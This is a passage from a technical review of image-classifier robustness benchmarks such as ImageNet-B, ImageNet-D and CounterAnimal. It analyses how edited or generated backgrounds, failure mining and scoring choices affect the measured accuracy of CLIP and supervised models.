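The caption edit is the closest of these to an everyday change of scene, since it replaces one lawn with another. It lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points in all three groups. The colour and texture edits lowered accuracy more, but they test less ordinary scenes, because few real objects stand in front of a vivid red background.

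The colour and texture figures also come from the hardest of four prompts. On all 5,505 photographs, CLIP's drop in accuracy ranged from 12.5 points with a prompt for textures to 19.3 with a prompt for distorted textures. For the supervised classifiers, the drop ranged from 9.3 to 18.0 points. A value inside those ranges is a better estimate of the effect of a typical patterned background than the figure from the hardest prompt.

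The adversarial drop for supervised classifiers includes ResNet-50, which the attack targeted and whose accuracy fell to 2%. The other six classifiers averaged only 25%. The method that generated these backgrounds may also have altered the object, so the 76-point drop is an upper limit on the background's effect.

Several figures in the published CLIP results look like printing errors. Malik and colleagues give the average adversarial drop as 46.25 points, but accuracy fell from 77.43% to 32.87%, a drop of 44.56. For the ImageNet-E edits, which they ran on their own photographs, they list an accuracy of 39.89% for CLIP's ResNet-101 at λ = 20, but the printed average of 73.31% is correct only if that entry is 69.89%. In the row for ImageNet-E's adversarial edit, two models of different sizes are both listed at 67.07%, but the printed average implies about 73.8% for the larger one. These apparent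 errors don't change the overall picture, though the ResNet-101 entry would suggest a collapse in accuracy that almost certainly did not happen.

### Missing context, distracting context and the wording of labels

An accuracy drop on a vivid red background could mean that the red interferes with recognition or that the model relied on the original scene. Malik and colleagues also tested photographs with the background masked out, which helps compare these explanations. On the 1,000 photographs, masking lowered the supervised classifiers' accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 14.3 for the colour edit and 16.2 for the texture edit. On the full set, masking lowered CLIP's accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 17.9 for colour and 19.3 for texture.

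Most of the drop in accuracy appears even when the background contains nothing to distract the model. This fits the idea that plainer backgrounds hurt accuracy because they remove information. The comparison is imperfect, because a cut-out on an empty background is an unusual image, and a model might fail on it for that reason alone.

The wording of the class descriptions also affects accuracy, at least for zero-shot models. The largest EVA-CLIP model correctly labelled 95.8% of the original photographs and 88.3% of those with colourful backgrounds. Malik and colleagues then added the background to the class descriptions, so that "a photo of a fish" became a photo of a fish in a vivid colourful background. Accuracy on the edited photographs rose to 93.0%, recovering about three fifths of the loss.

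They took this as evidence that the generator had not added unwanted objects to the backgrounds. It also suggests that the model could still recognize the fish. CLIP-style models compare a description with the whole picture, so a description that omits a striking background matches less well. A user who knows the background in advance can correct for this, but in most uses nobody does. This explanation cannot apply to the supervised classifiers, which have no label texts.

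Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny alterations chosen to make it fail, does not protect the network from new backgrounds. Li and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 15.3 percentage points of accuracy with random backgrounds and 57 with leopard fur, while the ordinary version lost 13.3 and 36. On the photographs of Malik and colleagues, one adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 30 points to the colour edit, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 10. The adversarially trained networks also started with lower accuracy, but that alone would not make their drops larger.

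### Object detection

Malik and colleagues also edited 1,127 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined the objects. They used the edited set, COCO-DC, to test Mask R-CNN, a network that draws a box and an outline around each object it finds. Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 here. The score rises when a detector finds the annotated objects and places its boxes accurately, and falls when it reports objects that the annotators did not list.

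| Background | Average precision, boxes | Average precision, outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.99 | 56.29 |
| Caption | 47.40 | 44.75 |
| Colour | 48.12 | 45.09 |
| Texture | 45.79 | 43.07 |
| Adversarial | 37.10 | 34.91 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that detectors withstand background changes better than classifiers do, and their colour and texture results give this some support. Mask R-CNN lost 17% of its box average precision with coloured backgrounds and 21% with textured ones, while classifiers they trained on COCO lost 24% and 27% of their accuracy on the same edits. With captions, however, the detector lost 18% and the classifiers only 2%. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because average precision and top-1 accuracy measure different things.

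The caption result is probably due in part to how detectors are scored. A caption of a street scene can lead the generator to paint extra cars, and a detector that finds them loses points because they aren't in the annotations. Extra cars do little harm to a classifier's score, since it only has to name the main object. Results for DETR, a transformer-based detector, are consistent with this. With caption backgrounds, its recall (the share of annotated objects it found) fell from 0.81 to 0.76, while its average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.53. It still found most of what it had found before, so false alarms may well account for a good part of the drop in average precision, though less accurate boxes would also lower it.

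### How precise is a measured drop?

A benchmark contains a limited number of photographs, so another set of the same size would give a somewhat different drop in accuracy. Comparing each photograph with its own edited version makes this uncertainty smaller than it would be with unrelated original and edited pictures.

To calculate it, give each photograph a score of 1 if the model was right before the edit and wrong after it, −1 if the model was wrong before and right after, and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the drop $\delta$, written as a fraction. Squaring turns both 1 and −1 into 1, so the average squared score is $d$, the share of photographs whose correctness flipped. The variance of the scores is then $d - \delta^2$, and the standard error of the drop over $n$ photographs is

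$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{d - \delta^2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Published accuracies only put bounds on $d$. The value of $d$ is at least the drop in accuracy and at most that drop plus twice the original error rate, because the photographs that change from wrong to right can't outnumber those the model originally got wrong. For CLIP at λ = 20 on ImageNet-E, $d$ is between 0.15 and 0.55.

If accuracy drops by 0.15 and a quarter of the photographs flip between correct and incorrect, the standard deviation of the change per photograph is $\sqrt{0.25 - 0.0225} = 0.477$. With the 4,352 photographs of ImageNet-E, the standard error is 0.477/66.0, or 0.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. With 1,000 photographs, it is 0.477/31.6, or 1.5 points, and the interval is about ±3 points. If the share of photographs that flip were at its upper limit of 0.55, the standard errors would be about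 1.1 and 2.3 points.

The large drops on both benchmarks are therefore far outside sampling error, but many of the small differences could be due to it. On the 1,000-photograph subset, the average CLIP drops of 18.3 points for colour and 18.6 for texture are indistinguishable. Each figure averages seven models, but all seven were tested on the same photographs, so averaging doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of photographs.

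The formula also somewhat overstates the precision of the results. It assumes the photographs are independent, but ImageNet-E has about 12 per class, and a background that disguises one black widow will probably disguise others. It also does not account for the choice of prompt, which alone changed CLIP's texture drop by 7 points.

### Why the same edit cost CLIP 15 points and then 4

The seven CLIP models that Malik and colleagues tested lost an average of only 4.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 3.2 points, compared with 15.3 in the original benchmark. If one prediction in ten switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the smaller drop is about 1 point, so chance cannot explain the 12-point difference.

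The discrepancy is not specific to CLIP. ResNet-50 shows it as well, and so do the other ImageNet-E edits that both teams ran:

| Model | ImageNet-E edit | Drop, ImageNet-E photographs | Drop, ImageNet-B subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Plainer | 11.6 | 2.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Busier | 15.3 | 3.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Adversarial | 36.1 | 8.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Plainer | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Busier | 13.4 | 3.1 |
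| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.9 | 6.9 |

In five of the six rows, the second drop is between a fifth and a quarter of the first. Since the models are the same, this regularity suggests that the difference comes from the photographs or the way the edits were run.

The most likely reason is the size and clarity of the objects. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept photographs in which the object covers a large area and stands out from its surroundings. A large object leaves less background to change and gives the model more of the object to recognize. Size can matter a lot, since ResNet-50 lost 21 points when the animals shrank.

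The filter for correct answers probably contributed too, most clearly for ResNet-50, which was one of the seven classifiers used in the filter. The filter's effect on CLIP is harder to judge. CLIP got about 80% of the originals right in both sets, so by that measure the filtered photographs are no easier for it. Its correct answers could still be more secure on those photographs if its remaining errors come more from confusing class names than from unclear pictures.

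The mix of classes is a poor explanation. ImageNet-B includes many non-animal objects, but accuracy fell further when Li and colleagues extended their tests beyond animals.

The edits may also have been milder. Malik and colleagues ran the ImageNet-E method at the software's default strengths, which may differ from the settings used to make the published images. If they used their own slightly enlarged masks, the edits would have left a strip of the original background and any thin parts near the outline unchanged.

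A researcher could settle much of this by sorting the ImageNet-E photographs by object size. If the drop for the largest animals were close to 3 points, size would explain the difference. Until that is done, neither the 15-point nor the 4-point drop can be assumed to hold for CLIP on other photographs. The comparison does support a narrower claim by Malik and colleagues. On identical photographs, their colour and texture backgrounds lower CLIP's accuracy by over four times as much as ImageNet-E's busier ones, which still somewhat resemble the original scene.

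### A second kind of classifier on ImageNet-B

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares two image classifiers on ImageNet-B. One is OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large open version of CLIP. The other is a diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to recognise pictures. It adds noise to the picture and has the generator predict that noise once for each label, using a prompt such as "a photo of a cow". It then chooses the label with the smallest prediction error.

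The generator was Stable Diffusion 2, which has the same text encoder as this OpenCLIP model. Any difference between the two classifiers should therefore come from how they process images, though they also learned from images in different ways. Fathi and colleagues used 525 photographs from the 20 classes with the best image quality and added a version with no background.

| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Original | Caption | Colour | Texture | No background |
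|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 97.52 | 94.48 | 92.00 | 90.10 | 97.14 |
| Diffusion classifier | 91.43 | 84.95 | 76.76 | 72.38 | 81.30 |

OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by 5.5 points with coloured backgrounds and 7.4 with textured ones. The diffusion classifier's fell by 14.7 and 19.1 points respectively. The loss of about 2 points given for OpenCLIP in the paper's text does not match these results. With 525 photographs, the standard error is 1 to 1.4 points for OpenCLIP's colour drop and 1.7 to 2.5 for the diffusion classifier's texture drop, so the difference between the two classifiers is much larger than chance would explain.

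Fathi and colleagues trace the difference to the scoring rule. The diffusion classifier sums its prediction error over the whole picture, so a large background adds a lot to the total even if it has nothing to do with the label. The ratio of the error in the object's region to the error in the background was 0.40 to 0.50 with the milder backgrounds and 0.25 to 0.35 with colours and textures. The answer depends on how the total differs between labels, so a high background error is not enough to change it, but it does give the background more scope to do so.

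The same pattern appeared with Stable Diffusion 3, a generator with a different architecture. Its accuracy as a classifier fell from 42.1% to 26.7% with textured backgrounds, but it started so low that the result adds little.

OpenCLIP lost only 0.4 points when the background was removed, whereas the older CLIP models in Malik and colleagues' study lost 14. OpenCLIP hardly relied on the original backgrounds in these photographs, so its losses with colours and textures must come from what the new backgrounds added.

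However, the task was probably much easier. The diffusion classifier's 91% on the originals suggests that the models chose among only the 20 classes, not all 1,000. A model can distinguish a goldfish from 19 unrelated things without the water, but the water is more useful when the model must also rule out dozens of similar fish.

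## What do tests made entirely of generated images measure?

Zhang and colleagues generated the images in ImageNet-D entirely from text, using Stable Diffusion 2.1, and kept only those that four models all mislabelled. This selection, more than the new backgrounds, probably explains why other models score so low on the benchmark.

### How Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues began with the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, which are mostly household objects. From Broden, a collection of images with labelled visual concepts, they took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A template turned each combination into a prompt, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" or "A backpack made of leather". This gave 52,884 object-background pairs and 8,927 pairs of an object with a texture or material. The class name in the prompt became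 the image's correct label. The full pool seems to have held well over 100,000 images, because they later drew 111,098 training images from those the models had classified correctly.

Zhang and colleagues used four surrogate models to select which images to keep. Three were versions of CLIP: ViT-L/14, the same network with a higher input resolution, and one with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They had tested one to eight surrogates and found that the accuracy of three other models on the remaining images fell as they added surrogates, though the decline slowed after four. The benchmark's difficulty therefore depends partly on the number of surrogates.

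A generator sometimes produces the wrong object, and mining concentrates those mistakes. If 1% of the pool showed no recognisable backpack or chair, every surrogate would misclassify nearly all of that 1%. Since the surrogates jointly failed on at most about 4% of the background pool, these faulty images could make up a quarter of the mined images. Graduate students therefore checked the images first, and then Zhang and colleagues showed a sample to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Ten workers judged each image, answering whether they could recognise the named object in it and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. Zhang and colleagues included test images to screen out careless workers, and the 679 workers who passed reached 91% agreement.

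These checks show that most of the images contain roughly what the label says, but the workers had an easier task than the models. A worker who reads "chair" only has to look for a chair, while a classifier has to pick the label from a long list. The question about use is also lenient, because a sturdy crate can serve as a chair, yet a model that labels it "crate" has hardly made a mistake.

The final set has 4,835 images: 3,764 with varied backgrounds, 498 with varied textures and 573 with varied materials. They are spread unevenly because some objects and scenes produced many shared failures and most produced few or none. Some errors look like direct effects of the scene. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket" and a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to search ImageNet for the photographs most similar to an ImageNet-D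 image, the search sometimes returned pictures with a similar background and a different object. These are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the errors the scene caused.

### Scores before and after mining

The table shows accuracy, in percent, for one surrogate and three models that took no part in the selection.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Background pool before mining | Background images after mining |
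|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (surrogate) | 74.64 | 95.79 | 0, by construction |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | Not reported | 20.64 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | Not reported | 12.38 |
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | Not reported | 7.68 |

Zhang and colleagues subtract the last column from the first and report a fall of 47 points for CLIP ViT-B/16. This figure compares accuracy on ordinary photographs with accuracy on generated images that show different objects and that other models had already failed on, so it is not an accuracy drop in the sense used for edited photographs.

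The first row gives a better idea of how often a new background causes errors. CLIP ViT-L/14 mislabelled 4.2% of the background pool, and some of those images must have been badly drawn. Because this model was a surrogate, the mined images make up at most 4.2% of the pool. CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabels 79% of them, so they add at most 3.3 percentage points to its error rate on the whole pool. It surely makes other errors on the pool, but Zhang and colleagues don't report its score there, which a user would most want to know.

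Zhang and colleagues don't state how many labels each model chose among, which also affects its score. On the ImageNet photographs, their ordinary ResNet-50 scores 65.8%, against about 77% for ResNet-50 on the full validation set. A shorter list of labels would have raised the score, so they probably tested photographs from the 113 household classes and let the model choose among all 1,000 labels. The list may have been shorter for the generated images, because one of the wrong answers they print for CLIP is "mixing/salad bowl", ObjectNet's name for a class that ImageNet calls "mixing bowl". If CLIP chose among 113 names for the generated images and 1,000 for the photographs, part of the difference between 96% and 75% would come from the shorter list rather than from the generated images being easier.

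The mined scores depend less on the label list. Sahota (2025), in *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, gave CLIP ViT-B/32 only the labels that occur in ImageNet-D and measured a score of 25.1%, compared with 21.6% in the original paper. Even if the shorter list caused the whole 3.5-point increase, the score is still low.

In the paper's comparison of training methods, the baseline ResNet-50 scores 10.2% on ImageNet-D, although ResNet-50 was a surrogate and should score zero. The baseline may be a separately trained copy, which would make different mistakes, or the mining and the evaluation may have used different label lists. The four training methods in the comparison make networks more robust to noise and blur, but none scored above the baseline. They evidently don't fix the failures that ResNet-50 shares with CLIP, but they could still help with ordinary changes of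 background.

### Selecting on failure and on success

The choice of images can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures of chairs on beaches, and ten of them contain no recognisable chair. Model A labels 70 of the other 90 correctly, an accuracy of 78%. If a researcher keeps only the 20 of these that A got wrong, A's measured accuracy falls to 0%. Suppose model B also labels 70 of the 90 correctly, and 12 of its 20 errors are on the same pictures as A's. B then labels 8 of the 20 selected pictures correctly, or 40%, although it is exactly as accurate as A on all 90.

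Now suppose another researcher tries to remove the ten bad pictures automatically, by using a recognition model to discard any picture in which it can't find a chair. This removes the ten, but also 15 of the good pictures that A got wrong, because different models often fail to recognize the same chairs. A now scores 70 out of 75, or 93%.

If A's accuracy on chairs indoors is also 78%, the beach has no effect. Selecting on failure would still make accuracy appear to drop by 78 points, and selecting on success would make it appear to rise by more than 15.

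This effect also appears with real photographs. Zhang and colleagues mined ImageNet itself with the same surrogates and tested three models on the shared failures. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on these photographs, compared with 21.9% on all of ImageNet-D. They present this as evidence that generated images are about as good as natural ones for finding failures that carry over to new models. It also means that mining alone, without any change of background, can produce scores as low as ImageNet-D's. The low scores on the photographs may be partly due to their labels, since many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, and Zhang and colleagues mention no human check of this set.

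The earlier test set ImageNet-A consists entirely of mined photographs, and its makers published how many they discarded. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph and deleted the photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 photographs. They then kept at most 15 examples of each kind of confusion, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of those by hand.

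DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, scores about 2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues selected about one in a thousand photographs for ImageNet-A, so the 2% doesn't estimate how often the network fails on photographs of these classes in general.

### What shared failures reveal

A low score on a mined set still carries information, provided the model was not a surrogate. If different models made unrelated errors, the surrogates' mistakes would say nothing about another model's, and that model would do as well on the mined images as on the whole pool. The ratio of the two error rates measures how far the failures are shared:

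$$\frac{P(\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{all surrogates wrong})}{P(\text{new model wrong})}$$

If the errors were unrelated, the ratio would be 1. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on the background images, the numerator is 0.79. The denominator is unknown, but the ratio is about 10 if the model mislabels 8% of the pool, and about 4 even at an implausibly high 20%. The human checks removed some of the images on which the surrogates failed, which complicates the calculation slightly but can't plausibly explain a ratio this large.

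ImageNet-D is good evidence that certain images cause many models to fail at once, including models with different designs and training data. This makes it useful for finding faults, but it can't be used to estimate how common such images are. The mining discards the images that models classified correctly, and a failure rate would have to count those too.

Mined sets are also a poor basis for ranking models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They trained many weak classifiers on a chosen model's internal representations, removed the test questions that most of these classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process. They did this with 18 models as the filter. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering,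 and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Guessing among the three answers gives 33%.

The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. When the filter was built on the same pretrained network as a model, that model usually fell several places and never rose. The questions that remained after filtering were also the ones on which human annotators disagreed most. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it.

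Three of ImageNet-D's four surrogates are CLIP models, so the set may be unfairly hard for CLIP. Even so, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 20.6%, against 10.5% for the supervised ViT-B/16. If the set is biased against CLIP, CLIP's real lead is larger. Sahota found that AIMv2, a newer image model that learns by predicting both text and pieces of images, scored 41.9%, against 25.1% for CLIP ViT-B/32. AIMv2 may be better at recognising objects in odd places, or it may share fewer mistakes with the surrogates. A score on the unmined pool would help separate these explanations.

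### A choice between two answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, early models that combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about images. These models reply in free text, which is hard to score against a fixed list of labels. The question therefore asked the model to choose the main object in the image from two options, the correct class and one wrong class. Random guessing would score 50%.

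| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 |

LLaVA's overall score of 49.65% averages results above and below chance. On background images it scored 52.9%, so new backgrounds alone did not bring it down to 50%. With 3,764 images the standard error is about 0.8 points, so that score is probably not luck. On textures and materials LLaVA did clearly worse than chance, choosing the wrong option more often than the right one.

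The wrong option was the incorrect class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 had given the most confidence. CLIP got every ImageNet-D image wrong, so this was always the answer it had given. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, which CLIP usually classifies correctly, the wrong option was usually its second choice. The models therefore faced both harder images and a wrong option that was harder to rule out on ImageNet-D.

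This is a particular problem for LLaVA, because its image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14. LLaVA-1.5 uses the higher-resolution version, which was another of the surrogates. The language model receives the picture as CLIP features, which helps explain why LLaVA often repeats CLIP's mistakes. Phang and colleagues found the same unfairness when the filter and the tested model shared a pretrained network. MiniGPT-4 is a better test of whether the failures transfer, because its encoder comes from the EVA-CLIP family, which supplied none of the surrogates. It lost 17 points on the background images.

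Those 17 points can't be compared with the 47 that CLIP ViT-B/16 lost, because random guessing gets half of two-option questions right. Suppose a model answers correctly without guessing on a share $k$ of the images and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a - 1$. By this formula, MiniGPT-4 answers correctly without guessing on 78% of the ImageNet photographs and 44% of the background images, a difference of 34 points. The formula is only a rough guide, since LLaVA's scores on textures and materials show that models don't always split their guesses evenly between the two options.

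Zhang and colleagues remark that LLaVA-NeXT did worse than the older LLaVA-1.5, although it does better on other benchmarks. This is true of the 34B version, but a 13B version in their supplementary results, built on the same language model as LLaVA-1.5, scored about a point higher than LLaVA-1.5 overall. The 34B version's lower score therefore seems to depend on the language model, or on how it handles two-option questions, at least as much as on what the image encoder recognises.

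### Generating ImageNet's own kind of object

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) also generated whole images in *Dataset Interfaces*, but they did not mine them for failures. They were concerned that images generated from a class name can differ from ImageNet's images of that class. Most plates in ImageNet have food on them, but Stable Diffusion almost always draws an empty plate when prompted only with "plate". A classifier might then fail on a generated image of a plate in the grass because the plate is empty.

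Their remedy is to teach the generator a new word for each class, with a technique called Textual Inversion. Vendrow and colleagues leave the text-to-image model itself unchanged and search for the word embedding $v_c$ that best helps it to remove noise from ImageNet's training photographs of class $c$:

$$v_c = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, v)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a photograph's latent with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, v)$ is the model's prediction of that noise given the prompt "a photo of a [new word]". The search takes 3,000 steps per class. The new word can then go into any prompt, such as "a photo of a [new word] on the beach". Vendrow and colleagues did this for all 1,000 classes and call the result ImageNet*.

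The plate example shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. When the prompt used the ordinary word, a ResNet-50 recognised 2% of the plates in the grass. With the learned word, its accuracy was 90% on plates without a specified setting and 75% on plates in the grass. When Vendrow and colleagues used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the network's answers again suggested that the missing food was the main cause of the low accuracy.

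ImageNet-D's prompts use ordinary class names, so its pool could contain many such mismatches. CLIP's 96% suggests that they rarely cause CLIP to make errors, perhaps because it was trained on varied internet pictures. They may cause more errors in networks trained only on ImageNet, and could explain part of the low scores of ResNet-101 and the supervised transformers.

The word is learned from whole photographs, so it can capture the object's usual surroundings as well as the object. A word learned from photographs of cows on pasture may add some pasture to a picture of a cow on a beach, and the background would then change less than the test intended.

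Vendrow and colleagues generated images for 23 changes, including backgrounds, weather, lighting, colours and artistic styles. They used CLIP to measure how well each image matched the class name and the requested change, and removed those that matched poorly. They set the class-match threshold so that a fifth of ImageNet's real validation photographs would fail. In a user study on five of the changes, workers found the right object and the requested change more often in images that passed the filter.

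The filter also favours images that CLIP can recognise, because it discards pictures in which CLIP fails to detect the dog along with those that have no dog. About 93% of the images with no requested change passed, compared with 80% of those in the grass, 63% on the beach, 60% in the water and 48% in the rain. Many of the rejected images probably lacked the object or the beach, but some must have shown an object that was hard to recognise in its new setting. Vendrow and colleagues also left out any class with fewer than five remaining images for a given change, which removes the most difficult combinations. The measured drops are therefore probably too small, especially for models that make the same mistakes as CLIP.

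With these images they compared many classifiers and described each change by two numbers. The impact is the average drop in accuracy across models. The slope $\beta$ comes from fitting a line through the models' scores,

$$a_{\text{changed}} = \alpha + \beta\, a_{\text{base}}$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ is accuracy on generated images with no requested change. If $\beta$ is 1, better models lose as many points as worse ones. If it is lower, the loss grows as models improve on ordinary images.

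Changes with similar impacts could have different slopes. Putting the object in water lowered accuracy about as much as studio lighting did, but models with higher base accuracy had a much larger advantage on the water images than on the studio ones. In general, slopes were highest for backgrounds, lower for changes to the object, such as its colour, and lowest for lighting, which means that higher base accuracy carried over more to new backgrounds than to new lighting.

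## How many of the errors come from the background?

An accuracy drop doesn't show what misled the model in any particular picture. Agarwal and colleagues give two examples from CLIP's answers on real photographs. CLIP correctly labelled a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams, but relied mostly on the water. It mislabelled a jaguar as a cheetah, although it relied on the animal. The first answer raises accuracy and the second lowers it, so accuracy is little help in identifying which answers depended on the background.

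One method traces each of a model's answers to regions of the picture. On photographs with edited backgrounds, it traces 15.6% of CLIP's errors mainly to the background. This figure probably understates how many errors a new background causes, because a background can change the answer even when the model relies mostly on the animal.

### Easy and hard backgrounds in real photographs

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset from real photographs, so no image generator could distort the animals. They took 300 to 800 photographs of each kind of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They manually removed photographs with wrong labels and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or took up less than half of the picture. They then sorted the rest into 14 types of background,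 such as snow, grass and sky.

Wang and colleagues sorted backgrounds into easy and hard by measuring how accurately a CLIP model labeled each animal against them. The model was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and it chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. They kept an animal only if accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, which left 45 classes with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. On polar bears, for example, the model scored 97.6% against snow and 70.9% against grass.

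Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs, but many ImageNet-trained classifiers had smaller gaps. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. They then repeated the split with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP, and most of that advantage disappeared:

| Model | Gap when CLIP chose the groups (points) | Gap when ResNet-50 chose the groups (points) |
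|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the first split) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50 (chose the second split) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Wang and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the two kinds of model learn different misleading cues. They may be right, but the reversal also means that neither split compares the two kinds fairly. As with ImageNet-D, a test is harder for models that resemble the one used to build it.

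The selection also picks up chance differences. The average class has about 160 easy photographs and 130 hard ones. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 6 points, more than the 5-point threshold. The gap for the model used to select the groups is therefore somewhat inflated. It fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues replaced their single text prompt with an average over 80 prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain most of a 15-point gap, averaged over 45 classes, in models not used for the selection.

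There is some evidence that the backgrounds themselves matter. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger web collection, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest images. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, as we would expect if CLIP had learned to associate animals with their usual surroundings.

But the easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo in the water is usually standing, while a flamingo against the sky is flying. The hard photographs of dung beetles show them in someone's hand. An unusual setting often comes with an unusual pose, distance or angle, and these could lower accuracy too.

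### Removing the background

Removing the background from both groups can help separate these causes. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut out the animals, then put each one on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the frame. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It should have vanished if the background had caused all of it.

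The segmentation model proposes several cut-outs per photograph, and for this result the program kept the one to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label. Using the correct label to choose the cut-out could distort the comparison, but the gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points, with a selection rule that did not use it.

More than half of the gap remains when the background is removed. The other 6.5 points may not come from the background either, because enlarging the cut-outs also evens out differences in the animals' size. For some models, including a ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered DataComp collection, removing the background left the gap nearly unchanged, at about 10 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

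Removing the background had a much larger effect on ImageNet-D's background images. It raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score from 17.6% to 60.4%, without using the answer to choose the cut-out. Zhang and colleagues had selected pictures that this network got wrong, so we would expect it to score zero on the full pictures. It probably scored higher because Rubinstein and colleagues used different prompts or labels.

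Almost any change to the pictures would produce part of that gain. When a set contains only pictures that a model got wrong, the model's answers can hardly get worse, and some borderline ones will become correct. Enlarging small objects should also help. Still, a gain of 43 points suggests that the background contributes to many of the errors on ImageNet-D, while on CounterAnimal it explains less than half of the gap.

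### COVAR and its attribution method

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a test of background sensitivity needs the same object in many settings and a way to see what the model relied on in each. Their benchmark, COVAR, has 396,000 pictures. Emu2 made 33,000 of them, the background set, by placing objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. The rest are altered versions of the pictures in that set. When CLIP ViT-B/16 chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, it was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the background set than on the original photographs.

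The drop varied greatly between classes. CLIP lost little or no accuracy on chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but more than 50 points on alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The last three have close lookalikes among ImageNet's other lizards, snails and small birds, so the background may have helped CLIP tell them apart. Chimpanzees fit this explanation less well, because ImageNet also contains gorillas and other apes.

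To trace the errors, Agarwal and colleagues use the way a vision transformer builds its image embedding. Each of ViT-B/16's 196 patches has its own embedding. An extra element called the CLS token collects information from the patches through attention, and its final state becomes the embedding of the whole image. The method has six steps:

1. It groups the patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings, using a standard algorithm called k-means. In a picture of a swan on a lake, one cluster might cover the neck and another the water.
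2. It blocks attention to one cluster $k$ by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity. Attention weights are exponentials of these scores, scaled to add up to 1, so the blocked patches get a weight of zero.
3. It measures how much the picture's similarity to the predicted label falls. If $s$ is the similarity between the image and text embeddings before blocking and $s_k$ the similarity afterwards, the fall is $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$.
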